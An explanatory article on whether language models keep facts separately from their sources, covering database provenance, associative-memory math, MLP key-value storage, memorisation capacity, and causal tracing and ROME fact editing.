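# Do language models store facts separately from their sources?

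## What would it mean for a model to store facts apart from their sources?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. After being trained on an enormous collection of documents, it can answer many factual questions with no supporting text in the prompt (the text a user enters). Researchers call the facts it can supply this way its parametric knowledge. The finished model does not include the documents, so it is unclear what form the facts take in the model and whether it retains any information about where each one came from.

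Wikidata, a free knowledge base that volunteers edit, stores the fact that Marie Curie received the Nobel Prize in Physics as a triple, made up of a subject (Marie Curie), a relation ("award received") and an object (the Nobel Prize in Physics). Odell, Lemus-Rojas and Brys, in *Wikidata Data Model*, list the qualifiers and reference that editors have attached to this triple. The qualifiers give the year, the other winners and the prize money. The reference gives the web address of a supporting page, its title, publisher and language, and the date someone retrieved it. Wikidata flags statements with this relation that lack a reference.

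A language model given the words "In 1903 Marie Curie received the Nobel Prize in" will almost certainly continue with "Physics". This is the same fact, but the model produces it as a high-probability word with no source attached. If a user asks where the fact came from, the model predicts more text, which may name a page that supports the fact, a page that doesn't, or a page that doesn't exist. Chat products that search the web do show links, but those links lead to pages the search found and aren't evidence of what the model learned in training.

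A fact's source is the document, author or website from which the model learned it. Provenance is a record of where information came from. *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, defines provenance a little more broadly, including the people and activities involved in producing a piece of data, so that readers can judge how far to trust it. The Curie statement in Wikidata clearly has provenance, but the model's "Physics" may not.

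### How databases record where an entry came from

Wikidata keeps the fact and its source in different fields of one record. According to Wikimedia's *JSON*, the official description of the format, a statement consists of a main value, a list of qualifiers and a list of references, and either list may be empty. In the sample record for New York City, the coordinates have a reference that names only the English Wikipedia, with no article, and the statements that list the city's boroughs have no reference. An editor can delete a reference without changing the fact. Around 2021, roughly a quarter of Wikidata's statements had no reference.

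Each reference in Wikidata is an object with its own identifier, linked to every statement it supports (Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues, *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages*, 2021). In the paper's example, a single reference to a Spanish biographical dictionary supports both the birth date and the death date of the painter Diego Velázquez. Someone who doubts the dictionary can look up every statement that relies on it. Wikidata can also store conflicting values, each with its own reference. Its verifiability page describes the project as a collection of what sources report. By that description, Wikidata records the population of Germany according to *The World Factbook* without claiming what the population actually is.

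Provenance is harder to establish when a system computes an answer from several entries, and a language model computes all of its answers. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) reviews three notions of provenance that database researchers use. In its example, a travel portal has one table of agencies with phone numbers and another of tours, and a query returns the name and phone number of each agency that offers boat trips.

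Why-provenance lists the rows that are enough to produce an answer. For the agency HarborCruz, those are its row in the agency table and the row for its one boat tour. BayTours runs two boat tours, so its answer has two justifications, each sufficient on its own.

How-provenance adds the way the rows combine, as a small polynomial. A second query asks for every city in which an agency operates, counting its home city. For BayTours in San Francisco the result is

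$$t_1 \cdot (t_1 + t_3) = t_1^2 + t_1 t_3$$

where $t_1$ is the agency's own row and $t_3$ is a cable-car tour. Multiplication joins rows that the query uses together, and addition separates alternatives. One derivation uses the agency's row twice, for the city and for the phone number; the other uses it once, with the tour.

Where-provenance identifies the cell a value was copied from. The first query copies HarborCruz's name from the agency table, but a slightly rewritten query returns the same answer while copying the name from the tour table. The where-provenance of an answer therefore can't be determined without knowing the computation that produced it.

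These notions have rough counterparts for a language model: which training documents would suffice for an answer, how training combined them, and which passage the answer's words repeat. *Proof-of-Retention* (2026), a paper on data sharing between organisations, also describes a forward query, which starts from one entry and lists everything it contributed to. For a model, that would mean listing every answer a given document influenced. A database can answer such queries because it keeps each row identifiable while it computes. Training does not keep documents identifiable in this way, and a model's parameters do not link back to the training data by default, as Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues point out in *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of provenance research on language models.

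### What training leaves in a transformer

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that it learns in training and uses to turn input into output. The largest models that Hohensinner and colleagues list have up to a trillion parameters. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which arrange their weights in a stack of similarly designed layers.

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at the last word of the Curie sentence can carry information about both "Marie Curie" and "1903". The layer's other component, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position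 separately, and many studies locate factual recall there. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token.

Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. They change with the prompt, while the weights stay the same, so a lasting store of facts can only be in the weights. Yet many of the experiments that look for such a store read or alter activations. These experiments may show where a fact passes through on its way to the output without showing where it is stored.

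During training, the model receives a passage and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually followed more probable. Each new batch of text adjusts the same weights. The algorithm never writes a separate entry for a fact or records the name of a document. The weights come to encode a source only if it helps predict text, and the same is true of facts. Sources might well help, since a document could open with its web address or a website could have a recognisable style. So the lack of a separate field for sources doesn't settle whether a model retains them.

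### Three claims that people run together

The claim that a model stores facts separately from their sources could mean three things. The model could keep each fact and its source as two linked records, as Wikidata does. It could keep the fact and lose the source, which is nearly the opposite. Or it could store facts in their own part of the network.

The localization claim is that a model stores facts in identifiable weights, apart from the weights that do general work such as grammar and reasoning. The linked-source claim is that each fact is linked to a source that someone can retrieve. The lost-source claim is that the model retained the fact from training but not its source.

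| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Localization | Changing a small set of weights changes one fact, in every phrasing, and leaves other facts and abilities as they were | The same weights also serve unrelated tasks, or the fact disappears only after changes across much of the network |
| Linked source | The model names the right document for facts whose source nobody could guess, and altering the link changes the named source but not the fact | Answers about sources do no better than guesses from topic and style |
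| Lost source | The model recalls the fact reliably, while questions, tests on its activations and further training all fail to recover a source that the training text did contain | Some method recovers the source from the model more often than guessing would |

The localization claim is independent of the other two. A model could store each fact in a small set of weights and keep no record of its source, or spread its facts over the whole network and still retain a trace of where they came from. The linked-source and lost-source claims can't both be true of the same fact, but a model might keep the source of one fact and lose that of another. Neither claim covers partial retention, where the weights might preserve that a fact came from encyclopedia-like text but not which article.

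The main obstacle to testing whether a model links facts to their sources is that it can guess. If a model attributes Curie's prize to the Nobel Foundation's website, that site probably does report the prize, but the model could have named it without any record of the source, because such facts usually appear there. A fair test therefore needs a baseline for how often someone would pick the right source from the topic alone. Famous facts are also hard to test because they have no single source. Thousands of documents mention Curie's prize, and any one of them would be enough to teach it. Facts that appear in only one training document make much cleaner tests.

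The lost-source claim is harder still to establish because it rests on failed attempts to recover a source, and a better method might succeed. A source can also only be lost if it was there to begin with. If developers strip the web addresses from documents before training, the model's inability to give an address isn't evidence that it forgot one. Tracing an answer to a document with outside methods doesn't refute the claim. Training data attribution, which estimates which documents caused or support an output, compares the model or its output with the documents themselves, so it can succeed even if nothing in the weights would identify the document without that comparison.

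Some authors call the lost-source case "source amnesia", a term from psychology for recalling information correctly but not where it came from. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, apply it to language models. They asked LLaMA-2 7B, a small model from Meta, to describe detritivores (animals that feed on dead matter) and then cite a source, and it invented a paper and a summary of it. This doesn't show that the model ever had a source to forget, whereas a person with source amnesia did encounter the information at some point in their life. Even healthy human memory may not store sources as labels. Chauvet (2024), in *Memory Traces*, summarises the "source monitoring" view in psychology, which holds that people usually judge a memory's source from its other characteristics instead of retrieving a label. A model that inferred a likely source from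 the content of a fact would be doing something similar. Chauvet also concludes that language models preserve the origin of information poorly, but the experiment behind this conclusion is weak evidence for it. A Mistral 7B model received short lists of words in a chat and had to recall them from associated or rhyming cues. The words were still in the prompt, and the experiment didn't involve training documents or test whether the model could identify where anything came from.

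### Four kinds of evidence

Behavioural evidence is the easiest to collect. A researcher asks the model for a fact and then for its source, and scores both answers. It is better to test several wordings, since a model can get one right and fail on a paraphrase. But the researcher cannot tell from outputs alone whether the model stored the source or made a good guess.

A linear probe can test whether a model's activations differ with the source of a fact. Suppose a model learned half of a set of facts from one website and half from another. A researcher records the model's activations while it answers questions about the facts, trains a linear classifier on those activations to tell the two halves apart, and tests the classifier on facts left out of its training set. If it succeeds, the activations carry some information that correlates with the website. The model's later layers may not use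 that information, even though the classifier can.

Researchers find out what information a model actually uses by interfering with it. Ablation switches off one part, such as an attention head, to see what the model can no longer do. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. The Curie sentence suits this method because she won a second Nobel Prize, in Chemistry, in 1911. The researcher runs the model once on the sentence with "1903" and once with "1911", then repeats the 1903 run while copying in the 1911 activations at one layer and one token position. If the answer switches from "Physics" to "Chemistry", those activations carried the information that decided it. Causal tracing, the best-known method for locating facts, is a form of patching. Patching identifies a place where decisive information passes during a run, but the weights that supplied the information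 may be somewhere else.

The remaining approach is to train a model on invented facts. A researcher writes short biographies of people who do not exist, assigns each at random to one of several made-up websites, trains the model on them, and asks it which website each person appeared on. Because the assignment is random, the model can't infer the website from the topic or from general knowledge, so a score reliably above chance has to come from training. This addresses the guessing problem more directly than any other kind of evidence, but the training is not very realistic. It tends to use few documents and many repetitions, often on a model that has already finished its main training. A link between fact and source that forms under those conditions may not form for a fact that appears once or twice among trillions of tokens.

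## How can weights hold many facts, and what becomes of the documents?

Training adjusts the same weights for every document, so it isn't obvious why each new fact doesn't overwrite the old ones. The linear associative memory, which is much simpler than a language model, shows how one set of weights can hold many facts at once. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites versions of it going back to 1972. It is simple enough that we can calculate exactly what happens to a source.

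### Many facts in one matrix

The memory stores pairs of vectors. The key $k_i$ represents a question, such as the height of Mount Everest, and the value $v_i$ represents its answer. Multiplying the value by the transposed key gives a matrix, and the memory is the sum of these matrices:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

To look something up, the system multiplies $W$ by a query vector $q$:

$$Wq = \sum_i v_i \,(k_i \cdot q)$$

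Each stored value comes back in proportion to the overlap between its key and the query. If the keys all have length one and are at right angles (orthonormal), the query $k_1$ returns only $v_1$. If $k_1$ and $k_2$ overlap by 0.3, the same query returns $v_1 + 0.3v_2$. The system then picks the answer whose vector best matches the output, which is still $v_1$. With enough overlapping keys, though, the unwanted terms can add up to a wrong answer. Garcia and colleagues call the wanted part "signal" and the unwanted part "cross-talk".

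A space with 1,000 dimensions can hold only 1,000 vectors at right angles to each other, but a huge number that are nearly at right angles. Two random vectors of length one in that space typically overlap by about 0.03. As a rough calculation, suppose a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix stores 10,000 facts with random keys and values. The right answer to a query then scores about 1, a typical wrong answer scores within about 0.1 of zero, and the best of the 10,000 wrong answers scores about 0.4. So the right answer still scores highest with ten times as many facts as dimensions, even though every fact is spread over all million weights.

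Facts also interfere with each other in trained transformers. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* that editing one fact can distort how a model represents other entities.

### A toy example with two sources

As an illustration, take an invented mountain whose height two documents report differently. The vector $k$ represents the question of its height. A guidebook, with source direction $a$, gives 2,410 metres ($x$), and a survey, with source direction $b$, gives 2,430 metres ($y$). All five vectors are orthonormal. Each document carries a source tag (text that marks its origin), so the source's direction becomes part of the key:

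$$W = x(k+a)^\top + y(k+b)^\top$$

| Query | What the memory returns |
| --- | --- |
| $k$ (the height, with no source named) | $x + y$ |
| $k + a$ (the height, according to the guidebook) | $2x + y$ |
| $k + b$ (the height, according to the survey) | $x + 2y$ |
| $a$ (the guidebook, with no question) | $x$ |

If the system turned these amounts into probabilities as a language model does, the first query would give each height a probability of 50%. Naming the guidebook would raise the probability of the guidebook's height to about 73%. The memory therefore retains some information about the sources, but no query makes it return $a$ or $b$, because it stored only $x$ and $y$ as values and every output is a mixture of those two.

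Someone who has the matrix itself can run it backwards. The transpose applied to $x$ gives

$$W^\top x = k + a$$

which contains the guidebook. A language model answers questions with a forward pass, which runs in one direction only. Information about a source can therefore be in the weights and still be out of reach of any question a user asks.

The forward pass can return a source only if training has stored the source as a value, for example by adding the term $a(k+x)^\top$. The query $k+x$ ("who gives this mountain's height as 2,410 metres?") then returns $a$ more strongly than anything else. Language models predict each word from the words before it, so a tag at the start of a document can only help form the keys for the text that follows, while a tag placed after a fact can become a value.

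Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) faced the same asymmetry in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* when they built a memory by hand for triples of subject, relation and answer. For each pair of subject and answer, they added three entries. One returns the answer from the subject and relation, another returns the relation from the subject and answer, and the third returns the subject from the relation and answer. An entry for one direction of lookup doesn't work for the others, which resembles the "reversal curse", the failure of models trained on "A is B" to answer questions that start from B. By the same logic, a memory that had to return sources would need entries for them too.

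Even a matrix that contains every source may not link them to the right facts. Suppose the guidebook places one mountain ($k$) in Peru and the survey places another ($m$) there, with $x$ now representing Peru. The memory is

$$x(k+a)^\top + x(m+b)^\top = x(k+m+a+b)^\top$$

and swapping the two sources gives exactly the same matrix. Both sources are still there, but nothing records which one described which mountain. A layer with a nonlinear step can avoid this, because it can have a unit that responds only when $k$ and $a$ occur together. Transformer MLPs do have such a step, so the loss isn't inevitable in a real model.

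Without the tags, the memory of the disputed height becomes $xk^\top + yk^\top$, and applying its transpose to $x$ gives only $k$. If the documents agree on the height, the memory is $2xk^\top$, the same matrix that would result from reading either document twice. No method could recover the source from that matrix alone, because any two documents with the same content would have produced it. The lost-source claim holds fully in this idealized case, but in real documents the wording and the other facts affect the keys even without tags.

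### What each document adds during training

The toy memory stores answers directly, whereas training stores corrections. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, apply a result from the 1960s to modern networks. If gradient descent (the standard way of adjusting weights to reduce errors) trains a linear layer, the finished weights are

$$W = W_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t h_t^\top$$

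where $W_0$ is the starting matrix, $h_t$ is the layer's input at training example $t$, and $e_t$ is the error signal, scaled by the learning rate. This is an associative memory with the inputs as keys and the errors as values. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) accordingly describes linear layers as memorising error patterns, and *Nested Learning* (2025) calls the stored quantity surprise.

A document that repeats a well-predicted fact produces little error, so it adds little to the weights. As an illustration, suppose three tagged documents report the same height $x$, with keys $k+a$, $k+b$ and $k+c$. The memory starts empty, and each step adds half of the remaining error times the key. The first document adds $0.5\,x(k+a)^\top$. When the second arrives, the memory already predicts $0.5x$, so the error is only $0.5x$ and the document adds $0.25\,x(k+b)^\top$. The third adds $0.125\,x(k+c)^\top$.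 The result is

$$W = x(0.875k + 0.5a + 0.25b + 0.125c)^\top$$

All three documents are equally good sources for the height, but the first left a trace four times as strong as the third. This difference depends on training on each document only once. If training cycled through all three until the errors vanished, their traces would end up equal.

The same effect occurs at the output of a language model, where the error for the correct next token is one minus the probability the model gave it. If the model gives that token a probability of 1% when it first reads a document stating a fact, the error is 0.99. If the probability has risen to 98% by the time another document repeats the fact, the error is only 0.02. The formula is only approximate for large models, because their training usually rescales the updates to each weight. The inputs $h_t$ also change as earlier layers learn, so a fact's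 key isn't perfectly stable across repeats.

Recall of facts in trained models does show diminishing returns. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia and counted how many sentences mentioned both the subject and the object of each test fact. They fitted the chance of a correct multiple-choice answer after $n$ mentions with the curve

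$$F(n) = 1 - \frac{0.88}{(1+n)^{\alpha}}$$

For the best model, with 360 million parameters, $\alpha$ was 0.12. This implies an accuracy of 12% for facts with no counted mention, 34% after ten mentions and 49% after a hundred, so the first ten mentions help more than the next ninety. Error-driven learning would produce this pattern, but the evidence is indirect because the study measured recall, not the trace each document left in the weights.

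In Irie and colleagues' formula, every training input remains as a term in the sum, so they say that nothing is "forgotten". That is misleading about the finished model, which contains only the total. As they point out, the same matrix can also be split into keys and values in other ways. To find out which examples contributed to an output, they had to record every input during training, so their method can't be applied to a model that has already been trained.

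They trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits and then on pictures of clothing, and used those records to trace what happened to the old examples. Accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. The digits' contributions were still in the weights, but the network failed to retrieve them correctly. Leaving the clothing terms out of the sum would have restored the earlier performance. In one case, the network read a clear "1" as a "3" because the image also overlapped with training pictures of dresses, which shared an output label with the digit 3.

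The researchers also trained a small language model of an older, non-transformer type on Wikipedia text and gave it a passage about a warship. The training passages that contributed most to its prediction came from the articles on three other warships and had similar sentence structure. A passage about the singer Nina Simone with the same structure was not among them. The prediction drew on several articles about a shared topic, so no single article was its source.

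### From the toy to real MLP layers

An MLP layer in a transformer consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, read the first matrix as a list of keys and the second as a list of values:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot h)\, v_i$$

Here $h$ is the vector at one token position and $f$ is the nonlinear function, which in their model sets negative numbers to zero. When a key matches the input, the layer adds that key's value to the residual stream. These pairs differ from those in Irie and colleagues' formula, which has one pair for every training input. An MLP has a fixed number of pairs, and each key and value is the accumulated result of training on all the documents.

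Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. Each layer's MLP had 4,096 key-value pairs, or 65,536 in total. They sampled ten keys per layer, found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In the higher layers, more of the patterns concerned meaning, such as text about television shows.

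Few of these patterns look like individual facts, and they don't look like individual documents either. For example, one key in layer 10 responded to the idea of being part of something. Its strongest examples included sentences about a team member, an Indian delegation and *Toy Story* being on a list of films.

The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of next words and compared its top word with the word that followed the training example that most strongly activated its key. The two words matched for up to 3.5% of key-value pairs in the upper layers and almost never in the lower ten. Random guessing would match about 0.0004% of the time, so the upper values clearly carry predictive information, but few of them amount to a stored answer. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's pairs, and in at least 68% of cases, the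 layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every pair in it.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) supports interpreting MLPs as key-value memories. It compares this approach with sparse autoencoders, a popular method that trains a separate network to find meaningful features. But a memory can be interpretable without holding one fact per entry. The evidence from Geva and colleagues fits a memory in which many entries contribute to each answer, much like the overlapping facts in the matrix above.

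Garcia and colleagues make the connection to associative memory exact by proving that a wide class of MLPs can be rewritten as a sum over stored examples, after a correction for how the examples overlap. However, these examples can be any sufficiently varied set of inputs paired with the MLP's own outputs, whether or not the MLP trained on them. We therefore can't use the rewriting to tell which documents the MLP learned from.

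### Building a fact store by hand

If MLPs can store facts, we should be able to build one that does so without training it. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of facts as a table that assigns one value to each key. An MLP stores the table if, for every key, its output matches the right value better than any other value. The constructed MLP maps each key to a short code for its value, then expands the code into a full output vector.

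Storing a given number of facts requires a minimum number of weights. Choosing one of $F$ values for each of $F$ keys takes $F\log_2 F$ bits, or about 20 million bits for a million facts. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must grow at least in proportion to $F \log F$. The construction by Dugan and colleagues matches this growth rate for some kinds of vectors, but MLPs trained by gradient descent were about 20 times more compact. The best construction by Garcia and colleagues narrows the gap to a factor of between six and ten.

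Garcia and colleagues also calculate how much room for error such an MLP has. The margin is the difference between the score of the right answer and that of its closest competitor. For evenly spread keys and values, their simplest construction guarantees a margin of at least

$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the input vector, $m$ is the number of hidden units and $C$ is a constant. The 1 is the signal and the square root is the cross-talk. Since the number of weights is proportional to $md$, a larger MLP can hold more facts at the same margin.

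A tiny positive margin is enough if the query is exact, but inside a transformer the query comes from attention heads, which mix in traces of other words. Garcia and colleagues found that a transformer could use a stored table reliably only when the margin was well above zero. Dugan and colleagues found that preparing the vectors so that an MLP could store more facts also made those facts harder for the surrounding transformer to retrieve.

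To test whether a transformer relied on its MLP for facts, Dugan and colleagues inserted a frozen MLP into a one-layer transformer and trained the rest of the network around it. They then replaced the MLP with one that stored different facts. On synthetic sentences about books and their authors, the transformer gave the new answers with over 99% accuracy and no further training. It would have kept giving the old answers if it had memorised the original facts elsewhere. Its prediction loss on words unrelated to the facts rose by about 3% or less.

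Garcia and colleagues used the same kind of swap to edit 10% of the facts in a one-layer model. They scored the edits on whether the new facts held, carried over to paraphrases and left the other facts intact. Swapping scored 0.999 out of 1, while the best competing method, AlphaEdit, scored 0.550. AlphaEdit and rank-one editing both modify the existing weights. Rank-one editing does this by adding a single value-times-key product to them.

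These experiments show that a transformer can keep facts in a replaceable part, so the localization claim is possible in principle. They don't show that ordinary training produces such a part. For one of their recall tasks, Dugan and colleagues removed the connections that normally carry information around the MLP and fixed some of the attention weights, so the network had to rely on the inserted store. Both studies also used a single layer and simple tables of facts. The tables had no entry for a source, so replacing an MLP replaced its facts without involving any record of where they came from.

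### How much fits, and what researchers count

Estimates of how many facts weights can hold depend on what researchers count. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, counted facts about invented people. They generated up to 20 million biographies with randomly chosen birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers, and trained models from scratch on them. Because the details are random, the information in them is easy to measure. A birth city drawn from 200 options contains about 7.6 bits, and a birth date drawn from 67,200 contains about 16.

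The researchers used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. This minimum was about 2 bits per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times in varied wording, and about 1 bit with 100 presentations. They estimated that a model with seven billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. Capacity per parameter falls sharply when useful text makes up only an eighth of the training tokens, but tagging the useful text restores most of the loss. Models with no MLP layers also came close to 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 presentations, so attention weights can store facts too. Showing that MLPs can hold facts is therefore not enough to show that real models keep their facts there.

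Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, removed facts from the measurement altogether. They trained small transformers on random sequences of 64 tokens, each token drawn from 2,048 options. A sequence contains exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no rule helps to predict it. They then calculated how many bits it would take to encode the sequence with the trained model's help. The saving is the amount the model memorised:

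$$\text{bits memorised} = 704 - \left(-\log_2 p_{\text{model}}(\text{sequence})\right)$$

The total rose with the number of sequences, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This is a lower bound on capacity, since better training might find weights that store more. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits were not used to memorise data.

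| Study | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Attributes of invented people, after 1,000 presentations | about 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | Sequences of random tokens | about 3.6 |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines these results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The range is a useful rule of thumb, but it shouldn't be read as uncertainty about a single constant, because the two studies measured different things. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimated only about 0.78 bits per parameter for small transformers that memorised random labels.

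Morris and colleagues trained models on growing collections of deduplicated web text. Once the data exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised less about each passage and became better at predicting text it had never seen. They suggest that this may be because the model has to share information between passages to save space. With enough data, it could complete passages from its training set about as often as new ones, so a correct completion was no longer evidence of memorisation. The accuracy of a standard test for whether a passage was in the training data, based on how well the model predicts it, also fell towards chance. These results describe the average passage, and an unusual or often repeated document could still be detectable.

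The same figures give a rough idea of how much capacity a model would need to remember its sources. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or roughly 0.002 bits per training token. If documents averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be 15 billion of them, and the model would have about 2 bits for each. A unique identifier for each document would take about 34 bits, so the model couldn't keep an arbitrary identifier for every document, even if it stored nothing else.

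Storing sources only for the facts a model remembers would be more feasible, but would still take considerable capacity. Identifying one of a million equally likely websites takes about 20 bits, more than twice as many as a birth city takes in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. Real sources are much easier to predict from the topic, and the easier a source is to predict, the fewer bits it takes to store.

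## Where in the network are facts found, and how good is the evidence?

The toy memory and the hand-built MLPs cannot show where a model trained on ordinary text stores its facts. Since 2022, researchers have looked for this location by interfering with models while they answer factual questions. The best-known experiments pointed to MLP layers in the lower half of the network. Later studies found a similar pattern in many other models but also gave good reasons to doubt that the pattern shows where a model stores each fact.

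### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for finding the activations that determine a factual answer. The paper mainly studies GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Each test runs the model three times on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the correct next word is "Seattle".

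In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers record its activations at every layer and token position. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. This obscures the subject of the sentence, so the probability of "Seattle" falls. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but restore the clean run's activation at one layer and one position, and the later layers continue from there. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carried information that the noise had destroyed. Repeating this for every layer and position produces a map of where the information needed to predict "Seattle" passes through the network.

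Two differences in the probability of the right answer summarise each test:

$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) by Hase, Bansal and colleagues, the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%, a total effect of 92.2 percentage points. If restoring one activation raised it to 40%, that activation's indirect effect would be 39.9 points.

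Over 1,000 facts, the total effect averaged 18.6 points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered an average of 8.7 points, nearly half. In "Space Needle", that token is "le", because the tokenizer splits "Needle" in two. The last subject token is the first position where attention heads have access to the whole name. Activations at the end of the prompt also had large effects in the top layers, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer from there.

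Meng and colleagues then restored only the output of the MLPs or only the output of the attention heads. At the last subject token, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention 1.6. Each figure comes from restoring a run of neighbouring layers together. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers do this because one layer's MLP contributes too little for its restoration to matter.

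A restored activation might help because it already contains "Seattle", or only because it contains an uncorrupted "Space Needle" that later layers use to look up the city. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers restored the residual stream but held the MLPs at that position to their corrupted outputs. Restoring the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring higher layers worked nearly as well as before. Holding attention to its corrupted outputs made no such difference. So the effect of restoring the lowest layers depended on computation in the MLPs above them, and that computation had already happened by the higher layers.

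From this, the researchers proposed that middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject at its last token and add what the model has memorised about it. In this account, attention in the upper layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

### Rewriting one fact

Tracing only involves activations, so Meng and colleagues tested the hypothesis by changing weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of one MLP as a linear associative memory, $W$. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, it needs a key and a value. The key $k_*$ is the activation that feeds this matrix at the last subject token, averaged over several short texts that end in "Space Needle". An optimisation procedure finds the value $v_*$, a vector that makes the model answer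 "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output. The edit is then

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The error, $v_* - Wk_*$, is the difference between what the memory should return and what it returns now. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, so the edit removes the error in one step. If $C$ were the identity matrix and $k_*$ had length one, the edit would add the error times the key, which is what gradient descent does to a linear layer in smaller steps.

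$C$ describes which directions other keys tend to use, and the researchers estimated it from Wikipedia text. It is used to protect other facts. For example, if $k_* = (0.6, 0.8)$ and many other keys lie near $(1, 0)$, a query with key $(1, 0)$ would receive 60% of the change without $C$. If $C$ is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, the same query receives only about 10%.

The researchers tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of about 22,000 false statements to insert. In GPT-2 XL, the edits made the false answer more probable than the true one in nearly every case, and in 96% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable 75% of the time, compared with 78% before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer inserted the false answers just as reliably, but the true answer was then more probable for similar subjects only 40% of the time.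 After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he invented the first vaccine, but it still gave the physicist Robert Millikan the same field as before.

The model can repeat these falsehoods without any training document having stated them. A model can therefore produce a fact fluently without any record of a source, but we can't infer from this whether it also records sources for facts it learns from real documents.

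ROME edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, and results on paraphrases were best at layer 18. These locations roughly matched the ones causal tracing had identified, and the researchers took the match as confirmation. They soon followed ROME with MEMIT, which spreads its changes over several layers and can insert many facts at once.

The formula also produces an enormous edit when its denominator is close to zero. Earlier work had found that this happens when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, reproduced the problem in GPT-2 XL by editing the model to place China in Antarctica. The edit made the model 50 times worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. Editing a fact about Germany did no such damage when "Germany" was in the middle of the prompt.

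### How the answer gets from the subject to the last word

Causal tracing doesn't explain how the model picks one attribute from all those it associates with a subject. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives a three-step account, based on about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J. Its opening example is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple".

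The first step is subject enrichment. As the vector at "Music" passes through the early layers, their MLPs add information about the company to it. Much of this information will be irrelevant to the prompt, because the model isn't yet answering a question about ownership. To measure enrichment, the researchers converted the vector at the last subject token into a ranking of words and checked what share of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose to nearly half in the upper layers. For Iron Man, the top words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers reduced the share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

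Information about the relation, "is owned by", moves to the last position in the prompt. When the researchers blocked that position from attending to the words outside the subject, across nine layers of GPT-2 XL, the probability of the right answer fell by 35% to 45%. The layers where this blocking mattered most came before those where blocking attention to the subject did.

In the final step, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the attribute from the subject's enriched vector. Blocking the path from the subject to the last position lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. In 68% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the attention output of at least one layer had the model's eventual answer as its top word. Just before extraction, that answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads did more than copy the most prominent word.

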